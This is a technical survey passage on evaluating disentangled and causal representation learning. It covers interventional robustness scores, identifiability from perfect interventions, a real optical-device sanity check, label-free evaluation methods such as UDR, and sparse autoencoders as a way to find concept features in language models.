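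Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, give the example of a robot that learns from 3D-printed objects. The printers may produce certain shapes mainly in certain colours, which makes shape and colour dependent in the robot's data. Suppose one printer makes 45 red cubes and 5 red balls, and another makes 5 blue cubes and 45 blue balls. Of the red objects, 90% are cubes. If someone paints all 100 objects red, only half of the red objects are cubes, because paint does not change an object's shape. In the notation of causal inference,

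P(cube | red) = 0.9, but P(cube | do(red)) = 0.5

The first probability is for objects we find to be red, and the second is for objects we make red. Painting every object blue would also leave 50% of them as cubes, so colour has no causal effect on shape, however strongly the two are correlated.

### Structural causal models and the pendulum

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each factor:

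cᵢ := fᵢ(parents of cᵢ, Uᵢ)

The *parents* are the factors that directly influence cᵢ, and Uᵢ is a random term that represents all other influences. The sign := means that changing a parent changes cᵢ, but changing cᵢ does not change the parent. An *intervention* replaces the equation of one factor, for example with a fixed value, and keeps all the other equations. A *confounder* is a common cause of two factors, such as the choice of printer, which influences both shape and colour.

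In the printer example, neither factor causes the other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, introduced an example in which some factors do cause others, and several later papers reuse it. Each image shows a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. The four factors are the angle of the pendulum, the angle of the light, and the location and length of the shadow. The two angles determine the location and length. For a pendulum one metre long and a distant lamp, the length of the shadow on level ground is

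shadow := |sin θ − cos θ · tan φ|

where θ is how far the pendulum has swung away from the lamp and φ is the angle of the light, both measured from the vertical. The instruction "change only the pendulum" can now mean two things:

| Action | Pendulum | Light | Shadow length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 45° | 1.00 m |
| Swing the pendulum and let the shadow follow | 30° | 45° | 0.37 m |
| Swing the pendulum and hold the shadow fixed | 30° | 45° | 1.00 m |

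The shadow's equation still applies in the second row but is overridden in the third. Consider an encoder that copies each of the four factors into its own latent dimension. If we hold the shadow fixed, only one dimension changes, as the strict definition requires. If we let the shadow follow, the same encoder's dimensions for the shadow change too. The Jacobian form of the definition holds the shadow fixed, since a partial derivative keeps all other factors constant. Testing it directly would require images with physically impossible shadows, which a program can draw but an ordinary camera can't record.

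Yang and colleagues avoid the choice by having the network learn the links between factors as well as the factors. Their causal layer computes

z = Aᵀz + ε

where ε contains independent random terms and the entry Aⱼᵢ gives the strength of factor j's influence on factor i. If a user changes the dimension for the pendulum, the network recomputes the shadow. If a user sets the shadow, the pendulum and the light stay as they were. The network can therefore draw a lit pendulum without a shadow, which never occurs in the training images.

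The network needs labels for the factors, and the labels seem to account for most of the match between dimensions and factors. On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 100%, the full model scored 95% on the pendulum images. A model with labels but no causal layer scored 94%, and a version without labels scored 21%. The causal layer mainly lets the model pass changes from causes to effects.

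Yang and colleagues also trained the model on CelebA, with labels for gender, smiling, open eyes and an open mouth. Changing the smile changed the mouth, but not the other way around. Once the network had learned a link from smile to mouth, changing the mouth could not change the smile, because the layer passes information only from causes to effects. Nobody had intervened on the people in the photographs, so the result is weak evidence about how smiles and mouths influence each other.

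### Interventional robustness

Suter and colleagues would leave the shadow off the list. They first define disentanglement as a property of the process that produces the data, and then measure how well an encoder respects that process. The factors may share confounders, but none of them may cause another:

cᵢ := fᵢ(confounders, Uᵢ) for every i

x := g(c₁, …, c_K, U_x)

It follows that p(cᵢ | do(cⱼ = a)) = p(cᵢ) for any two different factors cᵢ and cⱼ and any value a. The pendulum process does not qualify with four factors, but it does if the two angles are the only factors and the shadow is part of the rendering function g.

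Their score measures how much a latent dimension z can move while the factor it is supposed to encode stays fixed. For a factor value a and a setting b of all the other factors, the disagreement is

| E[z | do(cᵢ = a)] − E[z | do(cᵢ = a, other factors = b)] |

They take the largest disagreement over all settings b, average it over the values a, and call the result EMPIDA. The *interventional robustness score* is

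IRS = 1 − EMPIDA / (largest deviation of z from its overall mean)

Each dimension is matched with the factor that gives it the highest score. A score of 1 means that altering the other factors cannot change the dimension's value.

Suppose a dimension encodes two equally common scales as −1 and 1, but its value is 1 too high at one of 32 equally common positions. For the larger scale, the mean is 1.03 and the value furthest from it is 2, a disagreement of 0.97. The smaller scale gives the same disagreement. The overall mean is 0.03 and the largest deviation from it is 1.97, so IRS = 1 − 0.97/1.97 ≈ 0.51, even though 31 of 32 images have the right code. A score based on averages would change much less.

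Suter and colleagues found a similar case on dSprites. One dimension of a model trained with Kumar and colleagues' method ranked in the best 18% of all dimensions by the importance-based DCI approach and the best third by mutual information, but in the worst 4% by IRS. On average, the dimension followed scale almost linearly, but changing position or orientation could also shift it a lot.

IRS measures only modularity. Of the five models compared, the one with the highest IRS (0.72) retained the least information about the factors. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) also reports IRS for the pendulum images, whose factors cause each other and so fall outside the definition behind the score. On the paper's dataset of a robot arm and coloured lights, a β-VAE had an IRS of 0.982 and the paper's own model 0.999. Their D scores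 were much further apart, at 0.692 and 0.982, so a high IRS alone can be weak evidence of disentanglement.

Researchers can estimate the score without performing any intervention, if they have factor labels. For factors that do not cause each other, Suter and colleagues show that

p(x | do(cⱼ = a)) = Σ_b p(x | cⱼ = a, other factors = b) · p(other factors = b)

For the printed objects, this means giving red cubes and red balls a weight of one half each, instead of the 90% and 10% in the data. In a complete grid such as dSprites, the weights are already right. But the formula only works if the data include at least a few red balls. If the printer cannot make red balls, there are none to reweight, and someone has to paint a ball red to get an example.

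### A criterion without labels

Wang and Jordan adopt the same causal definition and write it as a condition on the representation:

P(zⱼ | do(z₋ⱼ = b)) = P(zⱼ) for every b

where z₋ⱼ stands for all the latent dimensions except zⱼ. A collection of images does not reveal whether this holds, because an unobserved confounder can also make dimensions correlated. They therefore look for a consequence that is visible in the data, and find it in the support, the set of possible combinations. If no dimension affects another, the support must be factorised, provided that confounders only make some combinations rarer and never rule them out. This proviso is called *positivity*.

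In one example, the feature "rabbit" restricts the feature "sea in the background" because rabbits do not swim, so the two features fail the test. A printer that cannot make red balls would also leave a combination of features missing from the data, even though colour has no effect on shape. The criterion would then reject a correct code, because the missing combination violates positivity.

To measure the gap, they rescale every dimension to run from 0 to 1 and compute the independence-of-support score:

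IOSS = d_H( S(z₁, …, z_M), S(z₁) × … × S(z_M) )

Here S is the support and d_H is the Hausdorff distance, as in Roth and colleagues' method. A score of 0 means the codes fill the whole box.

Wang and Jordan tested the score on images sampled from four controlled datasets so that the factors had correlations above 0.8. Each test checked whether the score could be used to distinguish the true factors from a nonlinear mixture of them. The table compares the score with *total correlation*, a measure of statistical dependence.

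| Dataset | IOSS correct | Total correlation correct |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.8% | 85.8% |
| dSprites | 98.0% | 16.2% |
| SmallNORB | 96.8% | 7.0% |
| Cars3D | 89.2% | 9.0% |

On three datasets, the mixture nearly always scored better on total correlation than the true factors did, because the true factors were so strongly correlated. This is good evidence that support is a better guide than independence when factors are correlated. However, the mixtures were random polynomials, which usually distort the box. The entangled code for the fruits would still get a perfect score.

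### What interventional data can prove

These criteria judge a code that already exists. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover both the factors and the causal links between them from observations such as images. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, explain why a single dataset is not enough. Suppose that c₁ has a standard bell-curve distribution and that

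c₂ := 0.8c₁ + 0.6U₂

where U₂ is an independent variable with the same distribution. One encoder outputs (c₁, c₂) and another outputs (c₁, U₂). The second code has lost nothing, since anyone can compute c₂ from c₁ and U₂, and it fits the images equally well.

A second dataset can distinguish the two codes. Suppose someone sets c₂ at random, independently of c₁, and records new images. The two dimensions of the first code are now independent, as they should be after such an intervention. The second encoder still computes (c₂ − 0.8c₁)/0.6, which now has a correlation of about −0.62 with c₁. Cutting a single factor off from its causes could not create such a correlation, so we can reject the second code.

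An intervention that removes all influence of a factor's parents is called *perfect*. If the intervention had instead kept the equation for c₂ and only doubled the spread of U₂, the second code would have two independent dimensions, one with a larger spread, and there would be no reason to reject it. Imperfect interventions are therefore generally too weak to rule out such codes.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proves results for factors with linear links and normally distributed noise. The table lists these results beside the more general ones from von Kügelgen and colleagues.

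| Work | Assumption about the factors | Interventions on each factor | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two factors with links of any form | One perfect | The links, and each factor up to its own transformation |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any known number, links of any form | Two different perfect ones | The same |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear links, normal noise | One perfect | The links, and each factor up to scale |
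| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear links, normal noise | One imperfect that changes more than the noise | Only which factors lie upstream of which others |

The order of the factors also remains undetermined where the links between them do not fix it. The first result further assumes that the distributions before and after an intervention do not match through a finely tuned coincidence. The theorems allow almost any smooth mapping from factors to images, as long as different factor values give different images. They do not require knowing which factor an intervention changed, but each intervention must change only one factor, and every factor needs its own intervention. Buchholz and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if any factor lacks one.

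The results with perfect interventions guarantee disentanglement in the strict sense even when factors are dependent or cause one another. This improves on theorems that assume independence. However, the linear theorem requires at least six datasets for five factors, one without interventions and five with them.

Other work relaxes individual conditions. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions on several factors at once, but requires the observations to be linear mixtures of the factors, which images are not. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) prove theorems about recovering the links in the causal graph without knowing the number of hidden factors.

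Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, try to do without interventions or labels by assuming that each factor is a function of its causes plus independent noise. They prove that entangled codes can still satisfy this assumption, with a counterexample that works like the code (c₁, U₂). In their experiments, which include the pendulum images, training still tended to find the causal structure. This is encouraging, but it was shown only for particular networks and datasets, and a user with unlabelled photographs could not check whether training had found the causal structure there too.

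### A test on a real optical apparatus

The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested how methods based on such theorems perform on measurements from a physical device. The device is a closed tunnel with a light source at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, are mounted on rotating frames between them. A computer controls five inputs, which are the factors to recover: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers.

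The physics is well understood. In most of the image, pixel values rise almost linearly with the brightness of the lights. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is a small constant, since some light gets through even when the polarisers are at right angles. The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, so (0°, 30°) and (20°, 50°) have the same effect. Reflections from the frames, however, create a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately.

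For comparison, Gamella and colleagues built a simulator that produces similar but noise-free images and sensor readings from the same inputs. They then tested one method from each of three families.

The first method was contrastive learning from interventions, developed by Buchholz and colleagues. The researchers drew the inputs from a linear causal model with normally distributed noise, as the theorem requires. They recorded 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for an intervention on each input, 60,000 in all. The table gives averages over five runs. Its last column counts errors in the estimated causal links, with a reversed link counting as two errors.

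| Images | MCC | Errors in the links |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

On the real images, the five runs also produced very different causal links. Gamella and colleagues blame noise, since it is the main difference between the two sets of images. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, and the camera adds noise whose amount depends on the polarisers. The theory can handle noise that is simply added to the image, but this noise is more complicated, and the program assumes there is none. The researchers suggest that noise could easily obscure the small changes between datasets that the method has to detect.

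The interventions also may not have been perfect. Gamella and colleagues describe them as shifts in the target's mean, which may have left the target's links to its parents in place. If so, the theory guarantees recovery of the factors only up to a linear mixture. This might explain why the MCC was below 1 even on simulated images. It would not explain the drop on real images, because the real and simulated images came from the same inputs.

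The second method, published by Yao and colleagues in 2024, compares different measurements, or views, of the same scene and extracts the factors they share. One view was the camera image, which depends on all five inputs. Another combined the electric current with readings from light sensors in front of the second polariser, and depended only on the three colours. The last two were readings from angle sensors, one for each polariser.

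The method recovered the three colours well from the image and the light sensors, even though different colour settings can produce similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the theory. It did not separate the two polariser angles, although it should have recovered one angle from the image and an angle sensor. That task looks easier because the sensor reading is almost exactly the angle. The networks for the angle sensors had learned their task, but the image network had not captured the angles. Results on simulated images were about the same, so noise was not the main cause of the failure.

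The third method, CITRIS, learns from a process that changes over time, using labels showing which factor was intervened on at each step. Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps and used 80,000 for training. Red varied at random, green tended to follow red, and blue tended to follow green. At 70% of the steps, the computer set one randomly chosen input to a random value.

CITRIS assigns a group of latent dimensions to each factor. Ideally, each group predicts its own factor with an R² of 1 and the other factors with an R² of 0. On real images, the average R² for a group's own factor was only 0.09, while the highest R² for another factor was 0.62. On simulated images, the values were 0.12 and 0.64. The researchers found no clear reason. They had left out the original procedure's step of choosing among trained models using the true factor values, because a user would not have those values.

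The images did contain the missing information. A small network trained with labels on 5,000 images predicted the five inputs with an R² of 0.976 on new images from the first two experiments, and 0.914 on those from the third. The image network from the second method, retrained with labels, recovered the polariser angles with an R² of 0.993, so its design was adequate and the difficulty was in learning the angles without labels.

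Two of the three methods did badly even on noise-free simulated data, which Gamella and colleagues describe as a reproducibility problem. They had used the original code where possible, repeated synthetic experiments from the original papers, consulted the developers and searched widely for good settings. Small choices in data preparation and network design still had drastic effects on the results. For the second and third methods, they cannot rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. Many other methods had no public, documented code, which limited what they could test. They conclude that theory is no longer the only bottleneck and that researchers need to put as much effort into making the methods work as into theory.

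They also state two limits of the test. First, a computer imposed the causal links between the inputs, since red light does not physically cause green light, so the experiment tests assumptions about how factors produce measurements, not whether real factors follow a structural causal model. Second, a method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail on harder ones, but success would not show that it works elsewhere.

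Even the first half of this argument needs qualifying, because only the contrastive method's failure shows sensitivity to real noise. The other two methods failed for reasons that have little to do with the data being real. Three methods are also a small sample, and they were chosen partly because their code was available. Still, the conditions were favourable, with five known factors, tens of thousands of images and interventions on every factor. *CausalVerse* (2025) instead uses realistic simulated scenes whose causal structure is known. These scenes allow more varied tests, but they cannot be used to test the effects of real camera noise.

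### Interventions outside the laboratory

For most natural data, nobody can intervene on the factors, and it is often unclear what an intervention would be. For example, photographing someone again twenty years later changes their age, but also their hair, their clothes and probably the camera. Painting wrinkles onto the original photograph changes only one effect of age, like redrawing the pendulum's shadow without moving the pendulum. Whether a rabbit can appear at sea also depends on what counts as an intervention. If someone can take a rabbit onto a boat, the combination is rare rather than impossible.

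Some fields do produce interventional data. Buchholz and colleagues give the examples of genomics, where experiments deliberately change a system, and robotics, where a robot's own actions do. von Kügelgen and colleagues add that datasets from different experimental settings, climates or times can also serve as interventional data, if only a few causal mechanisms change between them. Video provides a weaker form of this evidence, as in the methods that learn from pairs of frames.

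The reply is most convincing for robots. A robot can push a cup many times without touching the knife beside it, and its log records each push. But the cup's shadow also moves. Ordinary actions rarely set an effect independently of its causes, but the theorems require a perfect intervention on every factor in the list. For the shadow, this would mean making it independent of the cup, perhaps with a projector. Suter and colleagues' definition avoids this requirement by leaving effects such as the shadow off the list, but someone first has to know that the shadow is an effect.

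Differences between times or places can involve several factors at once. From summer to winter, for example, the light, people's clothes and the colour of the trees all change, which violates the condition that each intervention affects only one factor. The requirement that interventions cover every factor is even harder to meet. In the optical tunnel, the researchers could check all five inputs, but there is no complete list of factors for photographs of faces, so nobody can tell which ones still lack an intervention.

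## Natural images, video and sound without factor labels

Researchers who train a model on ordinary photographs or recordings cannot compute the usual disentanglement scores, because the data has no factor labels. To judge whether the model has separated any factors, they can inspect what it generates, compare several models with each other, or get labels from people, another AI model or a simulation. They mostly test these substitutes on datasets with known factors.

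### Looking at traversals

Researchers still usually check models of unlabeled images with latent traversals, which sometimes reveal entanglement that a label-based score doesn't reflect. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) compared two models with FactorVAE scores of 0.77 and 0.75. In the traversals, the model with the lower score was clearly less entangled.

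In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on such pictures, because flattering examples are easy to pick when a dataset has many attributes or a model's output varies between attempts. They recommend visual checks only as a supplement to scores.

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* quantifies the traversal by changing one latent dimension in many small steps and recording how much each pixel of the decoded image varies. This produces a heat map for each dimension, averaged over many images and several training runs.

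On CelebA, the paper describes five of its model's dimensions as sex, hair style and colour, skin tone and illumination, direction of the head, and background. Two of these descriptions include two properties each, like the "age/gender" dimension of the β-VAE. The heat map cannot be used to determine whether such a dimension is entangled, because it shows where the picture changes, and hair style and hair colour change it in the same place.

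### An index based on pixels

The same paper condenses the heat maps into one number, the Latent Space Separation Index (LSSI). Let Aₖₚ be the variation that latent dimension k causes at pixel p. The core of the index is

separation = Σ |Aₖₚ − Aⱼₚ| / Σ (Aₖₚ + Aⱼₚ)

where both sums run over all pixels and all pairs of dimensions k and j. Suppose one dimension causes variation (3, 1) at two pixels and another causes (1, 3). The differences add up to 4 and the variations to 8, so the separation is 0.5. With (4, 0) and (0, 4) it would be 1. Two further factors lower the index if the dimensions leave many pixels unaffected or if one dimension causes most of the variation.

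The index therefore measures whether the dimensions affect different pixels, not whether they represent different factors. On dSprites, horizontal and vertical movement change nearly the same pixels when averaged over all positions, so a model with a perfect dimension for each would have a separation close to 0. The paper calls the index a "non-causal proxy" because a high value does not show that the dimensions match the factors that produced the data.

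The paper tested the index on two simulated tables of numbers, with four and six known factors. The best model's index came close to 1 on both, so the factors must have affected largely separate columns, which suits the index. The paper reports that the index always rose and fell with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, but its results contain an exception. On the smaller table, a β-VAE had the lowest value of six models (0.41) on the version of the index meant for known factors, but the third-highest FactorVAE score (0.89).

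The values ran from 0 to 0.12 on CelebA and from 0.05 to 0.18 on handwritten digits. They could be low because the models are entangled or because the factors of a face share pixels. The index may still help compare models on a single dataset, but nobody has checked it against known factors on images.

### Agreement between separately trained models

Duan and colleagues propose that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones differ from one another, an idea they borrow from the opening of *Anna Karenina*. If so, models trained from different random seeds should agree when they are disentangled and disagree when they are not. They expect this because VAEs tend towards decoders with orthogonal columns, a tendency that Allen's later analysis also describes.

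Their score, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), works as follows:

1. Train several models with the same settings and different seeds.
2. For two of the models, measure the similarity between every dimension of one and every dimension of the other, ignoring signs.
3. For each dimension that carries information, square its highest similarity and divide by the sum of all its similarities. Average the results over both models.
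4. Repeat this with other partners and take the median.

If two models have the same two dimensions, possibly in a different order, each dimension has a similarity of 1 with its match in the other model and 0 with the other dimension, so the score is 1. If one model is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other, all similarities are about 0.7 and the score is 0.7²/1.4 = 0.35.

This addresses the problem, left open by Locatello and colleagues, of recognising a good training run without labels. Duan and colleagues tested UDR on models from that study, trained on dSprites and Shapes3D. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based scores, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so UDR agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed among themselves. Five comparisons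 per model were enough for a reasonable result. UDR also had a correlation of 0.8 with a measure of fairness, while the label-based scores averaged 0.72.

An advantage of UDR is that it doesn't require a predefined list of factors. A model can represent colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a label-based score penalises whichever representation doesn't match its list. UDR can score either one highly, as long as the models being compared share it.

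But runs can also agree because they share the same error. If every run replaced foot length and height with overall size and relative foot length, the code that suits an ordinary VAE best, the UDR score would be perfect even though both dimensions are entangled. Duan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming independent factors, but foot length and height are correlated in photographs of people.

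The paper lists other weaknesses of its score. A single disentangled model among entangled ones gets a low score, because the score depends on agreement between models. Models that leave out some factors often score higher than models that capture all of them. The score also assumes that each factor varies along a line, which excludes orientation.

Duan and colleagues report that UDR also works well on CelebA and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but the correlations with label-based scores all come from controlled datasets. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) later used a version of UDR to choose training settings. This version computes the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between two runs, with the second run in place of the true factors.

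### Attribute labels from people

CelebA labels each photograph with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling or wears glasses. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* goes a little too far in saying that CelebA allows only qualitative evaluation, because anyone can use these labels to compute the DCI scores. However, the scores are difficult to interpret.

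The list has no entry for the direction of the head, the background or the lighting. A model could follow the direction of the head perfectly in one dimension, and a score based on the list would treat that dimension as noise. The list also divides some factors. Black, blond, brown and grey hair are four attributes, though most people would call them values of one factor. Suppose a single dimension encoded hair colour and mattered equally for these four attributes and no others. With 40 attributes in total, its D would be

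1 − log₄₀ 4 ≈ 0.62

The dimension loses more than a third of the possible score only because of how someone wrote the attribute list. Many of the attributes also depend on each other. For example, few women have a goatee. A low score on CelebA can therefore result from the list as much as from the model.

### Labels from a vision-language model

Barami and colleagues use GPT-4o, a model that takes both images and text, to write the list of factors for video. GPT-4o first compares many pairs of clips and describes how they differ. Their program groups these descriptions into factors and drops the rare ones. GPT-4o then proposes a set of values for each factor, and finally chooses one value of each factor for every clip.

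The researchers tried this procedure on VoxCelebOne, a collection of YouTube interview clips. The procedure found six factors: background colour, hair style, hair colour, sex, lighting and shirt colour. The researchers added age group, skin colour, glasses, facial hair and earrings by hand. The longer list still omits head pose and facial expression, which both vary in the clips.

The researchers annotated 100 clips themselves to check the labels. GPT-4o agreed with them on sex in every case and on glasses in 99%, but on lighting in only 72%, on age group in 65% and on shirt colour in 63%. The disagreement may come partly from overlap between the values GPT-4o had to choose from. For example, the options for lighting include "dim", "warm" and "artificial", which can all describe the same lamp.

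This check used natural video, which is unusual among the substitutes, but it tested only the labels. Barami and colleagues also compared rankings of disentanglement methods based on GPT-4o's labels with rankings based on the true ones. The rankings agreed almost perfectly, but the datasets were Sprites and 3D Shapes, where the factors are known and easy to see.

They also built a benchmark of sequences in which some factors stay constant while others change over time. A factor may occupy several latent dimensions, so the benchmark does not test the strict definition. Some of its scores come from swapping parts of the code between two sequences and checking which factors change in the output. Others are versions of the DCI scores. The table shows the best average score among six methods.

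| Dataset | Content | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Rendered objects that turn and change size | 0.96 |
| Sprites | Animated cartoon characters | 0.95 |
| dSprites-Static | Drawn shapes that turn and change size | 0.83 |
| dSprites-Dynamic | Drawn shapes that move | 0.71 |
| dMelodies-WAV | Synthesised melodies on four instruments | 0.55 |
| BMS Air Quality | Hourly measurements from stations in Beijing | 0.42 |

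The scores fall towards the bottom of the table, but they are not fully comparable because each average includes only the measures that suit the kind of data. The swap-based measures, which Barami and colleagues say are biased upwards, are missing for air quality. The β-VAE scored 0.66 on one swap-based measure but only 0.26 on modularity, averaged over the datasets where each measure applies.

Only the air measurements are natural data, and their factor labels (station, year, month, day and season) come from the record of when and where someone took them. The season follows from the month, and the day of the month probably has little effect on the air. A model could describe the weather and the traffic perfectly and still score badly against these labels.

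Natural video has no overall score. Barami and colleagues trained the best method on VoxCelebOne and tried to swap the sex of two speakers. The change was barely visible, the faces were blurred, and the background changed too. They report similar problems with the other methods and suspect the cause is the autoencoder design that most of the methods share. Newer kinds of image generator might therefore do better.

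### From rendered images to real ones

One could train a model on renderings, which come with factor labels, and then apply it to photographs instead of labelling natural images. MPI3D allows a direct test because its photographs and simulations share all seven factors. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* trained 270 models on the dataset's three versions. Every method had a clearly higher mutual information gap when training and test images came from the same version. Models trained on renderings did poorly on photographs, even when the renderings were so realistic that a person can hardly tell them from the photographs.

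*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) puts numbers on the loss. It compares its own method, DEAR, with an unsupervised one from Chen and colleagues, using the FactorVAE score:

| Training and test images | DEAR | Unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Both simulated | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Both photographed | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| One simulated, the other photographed (two directions) | 0.49 and 0.56 | 0.36 and 0.34 |

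Guessing would score about 0.14, so some of the structure is retained. Both methods did as well on photographs as on simulations when trained on photographs. The drop in scores here therefore came from switching between the two kinds of image, not from realism by itself.

Settings transferred better than trained models. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* took the method and settings that did best in simulation and used them to train new models on photographs. This beat a random choice 72% of the time with the realistic renderings and 78% with the simple ones. When Locatello and colleagues transferred settings between unrelated datasets, the figure was at most 59%. The advantage may therefore depend on having a simulation of the same scene with the same factors, which nobody has for an ordinary collection of photographs.

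In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) study less closely matched pairs of datasets. They train a model on pairs of images that differ in one known factor, then apply it to another dataset, with or without further training on that dataset. They need factor labels for the new dataset only to evaluate the transfer.

They evaluate with their own score, which also uses pairs that differ in one factor. If only the scale differs, a dimension for position has the same value in both images, so its two values correlate perfectly across pairs, while those of a dimension for scale are unrelated. The strength of the link between a dimension and a factor is 1 minus the absolute correlation, and the score is based on how close these links are to one-to-one. It requires no trained classifier, and pairs that differ in one factor are often easier to collect than images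 that share only one.

Dapueto and colleagues conclude that some disentanglement persists in the move from synthetic to real images. One of their two real datasets is an extended version of COIL-100, a set of turntable photographs, with independent and fully labelled factors. The other, RGB-D Objects, is closer to natural data, with 35,000 images, three labelled factors that are not independent, and possibly some unlabelled factors. On this dataset, the scores can show whether the three labelled factors are separated from each other, but not whether a dimension also encodes an unlabelled factor.

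### Recorded robot actions

Some real data come with a list of factors because a machine caused part of what the camera recorded. For example, a robot's log records how its arm moved between two video frames. *GDLAM* uses such logs to evaluate latent action models, which take two successive frames and compute a code for what changed between them. Its own model divides the code into four groups of dimensions, one of which is meant to represent what stays the same.

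The test used 5,000 recorded movements from Bridge V2, a collection of real robot videos, with the seven recorded components of each action as the factors. The paper calls its scores "label-free", but the term applies only to training, since computing the scores requires the recorded actions.

| Score | GDLAM | Best of five other models |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.68 | 0.37 |
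| DCI | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The modularity comparison is unfair to the other models because the paper treats each one's whole code as a single group, which is bound to be informative about several factors. GDLAM cannot fully meet the strict definition at the level of groups either, because four groups cannot match seven factors one to one. By the paper's formula, a group that is equally informative about two of the seven factors still scores 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83, so a modularity of 0.86 is compatible with groups that each mix two kinds of movement. GDLAM's lead on the other two scores is better evidence because their formulas use single coordinates.

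In a further test, which needs no recorded actions, the researchers changed one group and measured how much the others responded. The unintended response was 0.05 for GDLAM and at least 0.24 for the other models, whose codes the researchers had split in half. This shows that GDLAM's groups are separate from each other, but not what they represent. The researchers acknowledge that the groups need not correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

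The robot case shows that researchers can use the label-based scores outside datasets built for the purpose. But the log records only the robot's own movements, not the objects on the table, the lighting or a person walking past, all of which can also change the picture.

Most natural data have no record of the factors behind them. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* states that, like most earlier work, it assumes the target factors are known in advance. The user has to choose a rule for mixing the codes of two images. For properties such as colour, each part of the new code must come from the same position in one of the two original codes. For separate objects, the parts can come from any position, since a scene can contain any selection of objects. On Shapes3D, the model had a DCI score of 0.89 with the rule for properties and 0.13 with the rule for objects.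 The researchers could measure this difference because Shapes3D has factor labels.

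## One feature for one concept in language models

Natural text has no factor labels either, but research on language models has revived the hope for a one-to-one match. A language model turns each piece of text into a long vector of numbers, called *activations*, which it recomputes in every layer. Each coordinate of the vector is called a *neuron*. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what trained networks compute internally, look for parts of the activations that represent a concept, such as past tense. These concepts take the place of factors, although nobody trained the network to represent them separately.

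Neurons usually don't match single concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes many neurons that are active for several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present, the two activations together show which one, although the first neuron depends on all three. If all three are equally strong, they cancel to (0, 0), so the scheme works only when few concepts are present at once.

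A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to recover such directions. Its encoder computes a code z from the activations h, usually with several times as many dimensions as h. Its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix W. Training minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where the second term pushes most of the code to zero. Researchers call each latent dimension of this code a *feature*. In the ideal case described in *C²R* (2026), which proposes a change to the training, each feature corresponds to exactly one meaningful concept. This is close to the strict definition, except that nobody has a list of the concepts. If it held, someone could read a concept off one number and control it by changing that number.

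A *linear probe*, the supervised alternative, is a weighted sum of neuron activations, trained on labelled examples to predict one concept. It can find only concepts that someone thought to label. An autoencoder finds thousands of features without labels, but someone then has to name them, usually by looking at the texts in which they are most active.

### A grammar with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well these methods separate concepts. They needed text in which they knew every concept of interest, so they wrote a grammar that generates sentences with a chosen voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.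 The four concepts can be combined in 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 ways, so this is a controlled dataset like dSprites, but made of sentences. It has 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

Adding more sentences that were both positive and about science could raise the correlation between these two values as far as 1. This affected only the training of the autoencoders and probes. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed the same, and the test sentences had no built-in correlations.

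They compared several kinds of autoencoder. The basic version, ReLU, uses the formula above, and Top-K keeps only the K largest values of each code. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged among the activations. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the difference between the activations for two sentences. They also included published autoencoders trained on large collections of natural text.

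The first score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Mueller and colleagues picked the best feature for each concept on the training sentences and measured its correlation on the test sentences. Using separate sentences for the test guards against the chance matches that Joshi and colleagues warned about.

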